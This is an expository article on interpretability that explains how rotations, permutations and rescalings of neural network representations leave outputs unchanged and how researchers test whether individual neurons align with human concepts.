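# Recovering human-readable concepts from rotated or permuted internal representations in neural networks

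## What it means for a representation to be rotated or permuted

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. At every stage, the network represents the input as a long list of numbers, and researchers want to know which of them stand for properties that people recognise, such as an object being round or a verb being in the past tense. Often no single number does, because training rewards a network for its outputs, and many different internal codes give the same outputs. The code may be a rotation of the human concepts, which can spread a property over hundreds of numbers, or a permutation of them, which keeps each property in one number but at an unknown position in the list. To read the network, researchers have to undo the rotation, the permutation or both.

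### Vectors, axes and concepts

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations of one layer, written in a column, form the activation vector, which is that layer's representation of the input. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore represents each input as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn as an example. The Matterhorn's vector might lie far along one direction for "tallness", along others for "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

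A point's coordinates depend on the basis, which is the set of axes used to describe it. The neuron basis has one axis per neuron. The computer stores the point's coordinates in this basis, so it is convenient to use, but that doesn't by itself mean its axes are meaningful.

A concept is a property that people can name and judge. Researchers more often write "feature", which has several definitions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The first definition is too broad, since "cat plus car" is as good a function as "cat". The second excludes any properties that a protein-folding network may have found but chemists have not yet named. The paper tentatively favoured the third. Decoding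 a network into words requires properties that humans understand, so a concept here is a feature in the second, narrower sense. A feature direction is a direction in activation space that someone proposes as representing one concept, so that the further an input's activation vector extends along it, the more of the concept the input has.

A rotation changes the basis while preserving all lengths and angles. It multiplies every vector by an orthogonal matrix R, whose transpose is its inverse (RᵀR = I). This definition also includes reflections. A permutation reorders the coordinates without changing their values. Permutation matrices are orthogonal, so a permutation is technically a special kind of rotation, but the two need separate names because they pose very different problems for a decoder.

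### Red and round

Suppose a layer has two neurons, where the first represents "red" and the second "round". A brick produces the activations (1, 0), a tennis ball (0, 1) and a tomato (1, 1). The next layer computes a score with the weights (2, 1), so the brick scores 2, the tennis ball 1 and the tomato 3.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees moves the brick from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and the tennis ball from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. Each neuron now responds to both concepts. The tomato, which is both red and round, lands on (0, 1.41). The first neuron outputs zero for it because the contributions from redness and roundness cancel. Someone who tested that neuron only on tomatoes would wrongly conclude that it responds to neither property.

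The network's behaviour doesn't change if the next layer's weights are rotated in the same way. The weights (2, 1) become (0.71, 2.12), and the brick's score is 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as before. This works for any rotation R, weights w and vector h, because (Rw)ᵀ(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Axes swapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick (red) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 2 |
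| Tennis ball (round) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Tomato (both) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Next layer's weights | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (1, 2) | |

The rotation leaves the score unchanged only if the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations directly. If the network first set negative activations to zero, as many layers do, the tennis ball's −0.71 would become 0 and its score would rise from 1 to 1.5. The network's architecture therefore determines how much a representation can be changed without affecting the output.

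Rotations change directions and reading weights in the same way. Doubling the first axis, by contrast, changes the direction for "red" to (2, 0), but the first weight has to halve to keep the reading the same. In general, an invertible matrix A moves a direction v to Av and a set of reading weights w to the inverse transpose of A times w, and the two rules agree for every vector only when A is a rotation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers routinely overlook this difference and treat directions to add to the activations and weights for reading them, both of which are lists of the same length, as one kind of object.

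Real networks behave like the toy example. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced the normalisation step of a 200-million-parameter language model with one that treats all rotated bases alike. They drew a random rotation and multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers share. The rotations changed the test loss, about 3.02 nats at baseline, by far less than changing the random seed does. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained transformers differ by a near-random rotation, though this is one independent author's result on small models.

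Superposition, in which a network stores more feature directions than it has dimensions, can also cause mixed neurons. The rotated pair shows that neurons can be mixed without superposition, since two neurons have room for two concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a similar point from Neel Nanda's glossary of the field, that a clean basis may exist but differ from the neuron basis.

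Swapping the axes still leaves each neuron representing a single property, but changes which property it represents. The brick now gives (0, 1), the tennis ball gives (1, 0), and the next layer's weights become (1, 2), so again no score changes. Someone decoding the neurons with the old labels would read each brick as round and not red, and each tennis ball as red and angular. This error can be hard to notice because the old labels still work for tomatoes, which are both red and round, and for objects that are neither. In a collection where nine objects in ten have both properties or neither, the old labels are correct for 90 per cent of objects.

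### Finding the axes and attaching the concepts

Decoding the rotated network therefore means finding the directions along which single concepts vary, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and then identifying which concept each one represents. The swapped network needs only the second step because each of its axes already corresponds to a single concept.

Finding the axes from unlabelled activations does not reveal which concept each axis represents. A method can return the two directions in either order, and usually with either sign, because nothing in the activations identifies one of them as colour. Ten concepts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, even ignoring signs. The statistical properties that distinguish an axis are the same whatever name it is given, so they cannot be used to check the name.

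The theory of the subject has a phrase for this leftover. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough observations would pin it down. A representation is identifiable up to X if the stated data and assumptions pin it down except for an ambiguity X. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give an exact version for concepts stored as directions. Let z be the true concept values, e the network's activation vector and M the matrix whose rows are the recovered directions. The method succeeds if

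Me = PSz

for every input, where P is a permutation matrix and S a diagonal matrix that rescales each concept by some nonzero factor. For the rotated network, an answer that came out as (−1 × round, 3 × red) would count as a full success.

Other definitions allow more or fewer differences between the recovered and true variables. The strong form in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also allows a constant offset on each coordinate. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) lets each recovered coordinate be any invertible function of one true variable, so "redness" may be recovered on a distorted scale. It also describes a weaker result in which only blocks of coordinates correspond to blocks of variables. Recovery up to an arbitrary linear map is weaker still, and leaves the decoder with mixtures of red and round in unknown proportions. *Complete or Sparse*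 (2026) treats this linear recovery as a prerequisite for asking whether the axes line up with single concepts.

Nearly all of these definitions allow the recovered concepts to be permuted. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, set the goal as recovery up to "simple symmetries, e.g. relabelings of the concepts". This is reasonable for a theorem, since the order of a list carries no information, but it is riskier for a person who plans to act on the recovered concepts. For example, someone who uses the old labels to suppress "red" in the swapped network will suppress "round" instead.

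If the axes are clean, naming them can take few labels. In the two-neuron example, one labelled brick settles the order, but a thousand labelled tomatoes do not, because a tomato gives (1, 1) in either order. Naming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) considers a network that learns to add handwritten digits from their sums. If its internal digits are perfect but shuffled, with 4 in place of 8 for example, comparing them with labelled digits afterwards restores the right names. This does not work if the network has collapsed two digits into one symbol.

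Naming axes is also harder than ordering a fixed list of names, because the decoder isn't given the list. An axis that is high for bricks and tomatoes might stand for "red", "warm-coloured" or "reflects long wavelengths". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. No evidence of this kind can tell the linguist whether the word means a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit. The right vocabulary also depends on the reader. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) points out that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. The paper defines alignment as a relation between the network's representation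 and a particular person's concepts. Alignment in this sense is strictly stronger than disentanglement, the property that each coordinate carries at most one underlying factor.

Labels can sometimes be used to find a concept's direction and name it at the same time. Subtracting the rotated vector of a tennis ball from that of a tomato gives (0.71, 0.71), which is the direction for "red". This requires someone to think of "red" beforehand and find two objects that differ only in whether they are red.

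### The assumption that concepts are directions

All of this assumes that a concept is a direction and that the activation vector is a sum, h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that much interpretability work assumes it, often informally or implicitly, and it is safest to treat it as an assumption.

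The assumption that concepts are directions has decent support. Layers consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in one step if the concept is a direction. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption more directly in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum resembled the vector for a picture of both. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair together gave the same result. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels gave no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, and the result concerns whole objects in one kind of network.

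Linearity holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect cases of both. In one, researchers used linear classifiers to read the board from the activations of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The classifiers reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when labelling each stone as black or white, but 99 per cent when labelling it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their colour. Results can also depend on the data. Adding and subtracting vectors from one well-known set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test, but under 30 per cent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has to name the model, the layer,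 the concept and the data, and that the looser claim that "some" features are linear is close to unfalsifiable.

When a concept lies on a curve or spans a block of coordinates, no single axis represents it, and the best a decoder can do is isolate the block and interpret its coordinates together. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An axis through Monday and the circle's center can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both have the same value on it.

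### The order of work

The best first step with an unknown representation is to list the changes to the representation that the architecture permits without changing the output, since testing outputs alone cannot resolve these ambiguities. The next step is to check whether each neuron already represents a single concept. If so, as in the swapped network, searching for new axes is wasted effort and may mix concepts that were separate. If the neurons mix concepts, sparse coding can search for axes along which only a few concepts are active at a time. In the framework of Klindt and colleagues, this narrows the ambiguity from a linear map to a permutation.

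Concepts can be attached to axes only after the axes have been unmixed, because any single name for a mixed axis is wrong. The next step is to test the named axes against alternatives, including the same axes with two names swapped and the axes that a second run of the method would have given. The second run matters because results can vary between runs. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions, can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. Even a correct name may belong to a concept that the network never uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information being present and the network relying on it. A classifier that reads "red" from the activations establishes that the information is present, but establishing that the network relies on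 it requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the output.

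## Which changes of code leave a network's behaviour unchanged

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that alters its internal code but not its outputs. The two-neuron network above has at least two symmetries, since rotating its code and swapping its axes both leave every score unchanged.

Most symmetries follow from the architecture alone. They can be found by choosing a point in the network, multiplying the activations there by an invertible matrix, and checking whether adjusting the later weights can undo the multiplication. It always can if only weighted sums lie between that point and those weights. Nonlinear steps restrict the choice of matrix.

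### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Consider a hidden layer that computes W₂s(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing weights, and s is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Multiplying W₁ by a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons. Because s treats all neurons alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: s(Pz) = Ps(z). The next layer only has to reorder its columns to match, by using W₂Pᵀ in place of W₂:

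W₂Pᵀs(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPs(W₁x) = W₂s(W₁x)

Any biases move with their neurons when a layer is reordered. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and two such layers have about 13 trillion combined orderings, all of which produce the same outputs.

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU allows a second kind of change, rescaling, because s(cz) = cs(z) for any positive number c. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. If the neuron's activations on two inputs were 3 and 6, they are now 6 and 12. Their ratio is unchanged and therefore meaningful, but comparing that neuron's 6 with another neuron's 4 isn't, because each neuron can be rescaled separately. The factor has to be positive, since multiplying the incoming weights and bias by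 −1 would turn an activation of 3 into 0. This means the sign of a ReLU neuron is fixed, whereas the sign of an axis returned by a statistical method is arbitrary.

### Why a rotation does not pass through ReLU

Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71). No later layer can correct this difference for all inputs, because rotating first makes some distinct inputs identical after ReLU. For example, (0, −2) rotates to (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU also turns into (1.41, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU maps the two inputs to different vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 0).

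Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out what does pass through. For an activation function s, they define the intertwiner group as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

s(Ax) = Bs(x)

for every x. Multiplying the incoming weights by A then multiplies the activations by B, and the next layer can cancel B. For the sigmoid function, the group contains only permutations. For ReLU, it contains permutations combined with positive rescalings, and the same holds for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. If there is no activation function at all, every invertible matrix qualifies.

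The ReLU group also picks out the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove that any finite set of rays from the origin that every matrix in the group maps onto itself must lie along the neuron axes. This is a mathematical reason to examine individual ReLU neurons first when looking for concepts, although it does not show that people will find those neurons meaningful.

They tested the theory on a five-layer image classifier with a baseline accuracy of about 87 per cent. They multiplied one layer's weights by either a random member of the ReLU group or a random rotation, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than the member of the ReLU group did.

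### Rotating the residual stream

Rotations do pass through one part of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. This part, the residual stream, holds a vector h of d numbers for each token of text. An embedding matrix produces the initial h. Each attention or feed-forward block then reads a normalised copy of h and adds its output to h. Finally, an output matrix turns h into scores for the next token. The activation functions are inside the blocks, after the matrices that read the stream, so normalisation is the only nonlinear step applied directly to the stream.

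Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

N(h) = h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the derivation for a rotation R in three steps.

1. Fold the gains into the weights. A matrix W that reads the stream receives diag(γ)N(h), where γ is the list of gains, so replacing W by W diag(γ) and setting the gains to 1 changes nothing. This has to come first because diag(γ)R and R diag(γ) differ unless all the gains are equal.
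2. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left. These are the embedding matrix and the final matrix of each block. Biases added to the stream also need the factor R.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. These are the query, key and value matrices of attention, the first matrices of each feed-forward block, and the output matrix.

The stream now starts as Rh instead of h. A rotation preserves length, so N(Rh) = RN(h), and a reading matrix computes WRᵀRN(h) = WN(h), as before. The values inside the block therefore don't change. The block's result u is added to the stream as Ru, giving Rh + Ru = R(h + u), which is the old stream rotated. The same argument applies to each later block, and the output matrix cancels the last R.

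Every block must use the same rotation R, because its output is added to the shared stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rotation for each block, and so has to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past each block. An unmodified transformer therefore has one unknown rotation for the whole stream, which amounts to about 8.4 million free parameters for a stream of 4,096 numbers. A concept can still change direction from layer to layer, even though the layers share this rotation.

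This symmetry concerns what the network computes, but training can still favour some axes over others. For example, the common optimiser Adam can cause this because it scales each weight's update separately (Jackson, 2023, *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*).

### Normalisations that single out a direction

Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation generally moves that direction. For example, (2, 2) has mean 2 and becomes (0, 0). Rotating it by 45 degrees first gives (0, 2.83), which becomes (−1.41, 1.41) after the subtraction, so LayerNorm no longer removes the component it used to discard. The only rotations that leave the behaviour of such a model unchanged as it stands are those that map the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite.

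*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) gets round this without approximation. It moves the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so that the stream always has mean zero, and moves the gains and offsets into the matrices that read from it. This leaves only RMSNorm, up to a constant factor, which allows any rotation of the stream.

If every reading matrix comes after a LayerNorm, nothing written along the all-ones direction can affect the output. A classifier trained on the raw stream could still find a concept there that the network cannot use.

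In some newer models, rearranging weights can't restore the rotation symmetry. Gemma-2, a language model from Google, applies a further RMSNorm with its own gains to each block's result before adding it to the stream. A normalisation separates those gains from the block's last matrix, so no neighbouring matrix can absorb them. If the gains all differ in size, the only rotations that still leave the network's behaviour unchanged are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. The extra step is easy to miss. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that recording block outputs in the usual place, which is correct for the Qwen and Llama models, gave contributions that did not add up on Gemma-2, with a median relative error of 0.94. Recording after the extra normalisation reduced the error to 8 × 10⁻⁸.

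A numerical test is quicker than a proof for checking whether an unfamiliar normalisation commutes with rotation. The test in *KroQuant* (2026) rotates random vectors, normalises them, rotates them back, and compares the result with normalising alone. The two results matched to floating-point precision for RMSNorm without gains, but differed by amounts of order 1 for LayerNorm, BatchNorm and three others.

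### Inside the attention heads

Attention lets the vector at one token draw on the vectors at others. Each attention head computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x for every token, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A, and W_K by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every dot product unchanged:

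(AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K

An attention head passes a weighted sum of value vectors W_V x between tokens, and the matrix W_O writes the result to the residual stream. Multiplying every value vector by an invertible matrix B multiplies their weighted sum by B, which W_O B⁻¹ then cancels, so BW_V and W_O B⁻¹ work just as well as W_V and W_O. The freedom inside a head is larger than in the residual stream, since A and B can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their results.

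Most recent language models restrict A by using rotary position encoding. The encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A matrix A cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. That leaves one angle and one scale factor per pair, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. In a head with 128 dimensions, the free parameters in A fall from 16,384 to 128. The values are unaffected because the encoding applies only to queries and keys.

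Tran and colleagues also prove that the list is complete for a single attention layer. Two rotary attention layers that compute the same function must differ by one of these changes, except for special weights that training would almost never produce. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) had proved the corresponding result for attention without rotary encoding.

A decoder should avoid naming single coordinates of a query, key or value. The products W_QᵀW_K (without rotary encoding) and W_O W_V are safer to study, because no change of basis inside the head alters them.

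### Exact rotations in model compression

Engineers already use these symmetries to shrink trained language models. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream so that its axes follow the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the axes with the least variation. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 per cent of Llama-2 70B's parameters this way and kept 99 per cent of its zero-shot performance. The loss comes from the deletion, since the rotation alone leaves the model's output unchanged up to rounding.

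*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates Llama-2 models for a different reason. A few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, which makes it hard to store the activations with only 4 bits per number. A randomised rotation spreads those values over all the coordinates, which removes the outliers without changing the output. The outliers therefore depend on the choice of axes, and a coordinate with unusually large values does not necessarily represent something important.

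*QuaRot* also shows the practical limits of this symmetry. The method merges its rotations of the residual stream and of the values inside each attention head into the stored weights. It can't do this for rotations applied after the feed-forward activation function or the rotary encoding, so it performs those while the model runs. Anyone interpreting a compressed model should check for such rotations, because feature directions found in the original won't match the compressed model unless they are rotated the same way.

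### A list for common components

The table lists the symmetries of the components above. Gated feed-forward layers multiply the output of an activation function by a second weighted sum. Their row follows from the same reasoning, because scaling the second sum by any nonzero number has no effect on the layer's output if the outgoing weights are divided by that number.

| Component | Changes that preserve the output | Consequence for reading single coordinates |
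|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, sigmoid | Permutations | Activations are fixed, but positions are arbitrary |
| Hidden layer, ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | Sign and relative strength are fixed, but units are arbitrary |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Permutations and nonzero rescalings | Sign is arbitrary too |
| Hidden layer, no activation function | All invertible matrices | Single coordinates have no fixed meaning |
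| Residual stream, RMSNorm | One rotation shared by all layers, once gains are folded in | Only lengths and angles are fixed |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | The same, after moving the mean subtraction into the weights | The same, and the all-ones component has no effect |
| Residual stream, extra norm with unequal gains after each block | Permutations and sign flips | Coordinates can't mix, but order and sign are arbitrary |
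| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | One invertible matrix per head | Only the dot products are fixed |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | One angle and one scale factor per coordinate pair | Pairs stay separate, but the axes within a pair are arbitrary |
| Values | One invertible matrix per head | Only the product W_O W_V is fixed |
| Heads in a layer | Permutations | Head numbers carry no meaning |

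When attention heads share parts, they must also share any change of code applied to those parts. In grouped-query attention, for instance, several query heads use the same keys and values, so *GaugeQuant* (2026) assigns one value rotation to the whole group.

A list assembled this way may be incomplete, since Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterises all the symmetries across the layers of a deep network. The list also covers only networks of the same width. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes changes that add neurons without affecting the output. One is to copy a neuron and divide its outgoing weights between the two copies in any proportion, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Another is to add copies whose outgoing weights sum to zero, so that they respond to inputs but together contribute nothing. A decoder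 therefore can't determine from outputs alone how many neurons represent a concept, or whether an active group of neurons affects the output.

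## Testing whether individual neurons are already the right axes

The symmetries of a ReLU layer make its neurons the natural first place to look for concepts. But people often see a theme in the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, whether or not the neuron represents one. A decoder therefore has to check whether neurons match human concepts better than arbitrary axes through the same space.

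### The rotation test

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet (an early image classifier) trained to recognise places. Each unit produces a map of activations over the image, so they could check whether its active region matched the location of an object such as a lamp.

Network Dissection set a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of image locations. It then compared the region above the threshold with the labelled regions for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The match score was the area of the two regions' overlap divided by the area of their union, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept, and the layer's score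 was the number of different concepts with a detector. The 0.04 cut-off is lenient, but other values changed the counts and not the ranking of networks.

Next they drew a random rotation Q, applied it to the layer's activations, and scored the 256 new coordinates as if they were units. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, from no rotation at α = 0 to the full Q at α = 1, and the count fell as α increased.

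The rotation destroys no information, so the 80 per cent fall in matched concepts is evidence that the neurons form a special basis. If concepts were readable along most directions, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did, though different ones. Earlier work had suggested this, reporting no distinction between single units and random combinations of them. The rotated count also helps estimate how many matches are due to luck. With 256 units and 1,200 concepts, some units may pass the cut-off by chance, and the random axes have just as many chances to do so.

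Individual neurons can match more concepts than random axes do without being the best axes. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 independent angles, so a few random rotations can't rule out another basis that matches even more concepts. The score also leaves out any concept that isn't labeled in the dataset.

### Why training can favour one basis

ReLU gives the neuron axes a special role regardless of how the network is trained. The axes of a transformer's residual stream have no such built-in role, but training can still make them special if the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) depends on the choice of axes.

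Plain gradient descent doesn't. It changes the weights w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. If the weights are written in rotated coordinates as Rw, the gradient becomes Rg, and one step leads to

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

This is the old result, rotated. The same holds for every later step, so gradient descent commutes with rotations.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each coordinate's squared gradient and divides that coordinate's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, this reduces each gradient entry to its sign. If we ignore the minus sign and the step size, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step of (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again (1, 1). Rotating the original step would have given (0, 1.41), so training in the rotated coordinates no longer matches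 a rotated copy of the original run. Swapping coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this mismatch. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) prove in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* that gradient descent commutes with every rotation but Adam commutes only with permutations. Singh (2026) adds in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam also commutes with sign flips.

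Singh tested the consequences by training pairs of twin transformers that computed the same function at the start. The networks had two layers and four attention heads, and learned addition modulo 47. To make a twin, Singh multiplied each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation, which leaves every attention score unchanged. Both twins then received the same data in the same order. As a control for rounding error, Singh also trained pairs whose weights differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

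Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than those of the control pair. By the end of training, the product W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 per cent between the twins. The rotation can't change this product, so Adam had reached a different solution rather than the same one in new coordinates. The twins stayed as close as the control pair under stochastic gradient descent and under a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all coordinates, so the cause is Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. Muon, a newer optimiser, also commutes with these rotations, and its rotated twins drifted apart no more than its control twins. It is therefore worth checking which optimiser trained a model before assuming that training made its axes special. Singh is the sole author and worked mostly with small networks, though the twins also diverged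 at the width of GPT-2 small.

Adam also works better in some coordinates than in others. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated Adam's updates back, so each network kept its usual form. Rotating the gradients of all the weights together slowed training by 16 per cent for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters and by 96 per cent for a small vision transformer. Training barely changed for ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did not significantly hurt training, so the slowdown came from mixing the gradients of different neurons' weights.

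These rotations act on weights and can mix different layers, so most of them don't correspond to a change of basis in any single representation. Experiments with them show that Adam benefits from the usual coordinates, but those coordinates aren't the best available. GPT-2 trained faster when Maes and colleagues chose rotations from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient than it did with no rotation.

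### Outliers in the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of a privileged basis in their 200-million-parameter language model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in a test batch. This would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary, because a feature with a random direction contributes only about 3 per cent (1/√1280) of its length to each coordinate.

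To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when a few values are extreme. They computed it across the coordinates of each activation vector and averaged over many tokens, whereas methods that search for axes compute it along one axis over many inputs. The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a bell curve, so an arbitrary basis should give about 3. A single outlier 20 times the typical size of the other 1,279 coordinates would raise this to about 74.

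The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since features with normally distributed activations would also produce it.

The outliers persisted in a model without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm was not the cause. Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks that read from and write to it. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. In the model with one rotation shared by all blocks, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed. In the model with a separate rotation for every read and write, they almost vanished. Elhage and colleagues took this as strong evidence against rounding error as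 the cause and tentatively attributed the outliers to the Adam optimizer.

A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports them. A 12-million-parameter model developed outliers when trained with Adam but showed no privileged basis when trained with SGD. SGD usually trains transformers more slowly, so part of the difference could be because the SGD model was less fully trained.

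### Privileged axes and meaningful axes

A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats it differently from its rotations. The claim that its axes match human concepts needs separate evidence. Kurtosis and twin experiments can't support that claim because they involve no human concepts. The outliers in the residual stream, for example, may represent nothing that a person could name.

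If nothing in the network privileges a particular basis, training is equally likely to produce any rotation of the representation, and concepts would line up with the axes only by coincidence. A privileged basis makes alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it. In a transformer, concepts are therefore more likely to line up with the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, which have an activation function, than with the coordinates of the residual stream.

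### Reading neurons in language models

The argument against treating individual neurons as the right axes is that many respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, while the neurons typically activated in multiple unrelated contexts. The features also had almost nothing in common with their most correlated neurons.

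More recent work has found neurons more useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They set everything outside the chosen set to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. With their best method for ranking units, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of that preference, roughly matching features from sparse autoencoders. With a more common ranking method, sets of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of coordinates from the feed-forward blocks' outputs.

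Arora and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, which privileges the neuron axes but not the output axes. That is plausible, but their comparison changes both the axes and the place in the block where they measure. Randomly rotating the neuron activations would isolate the effect of the axes.

A small set of neurons isn't necessarily readable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method found 257 important neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" altered its top answer. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest, but it gives little information about the other 234.

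In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted how many of a transcoder's features matched a single neuron. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input with a few active features from a large dictionary. Its features can point in directions unrelated to the neurons. A feature counted as a match if its cosine similarity with a neuron was above 0.6 or 0.7 on both the input and the output side. This is a strict criterion because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0.

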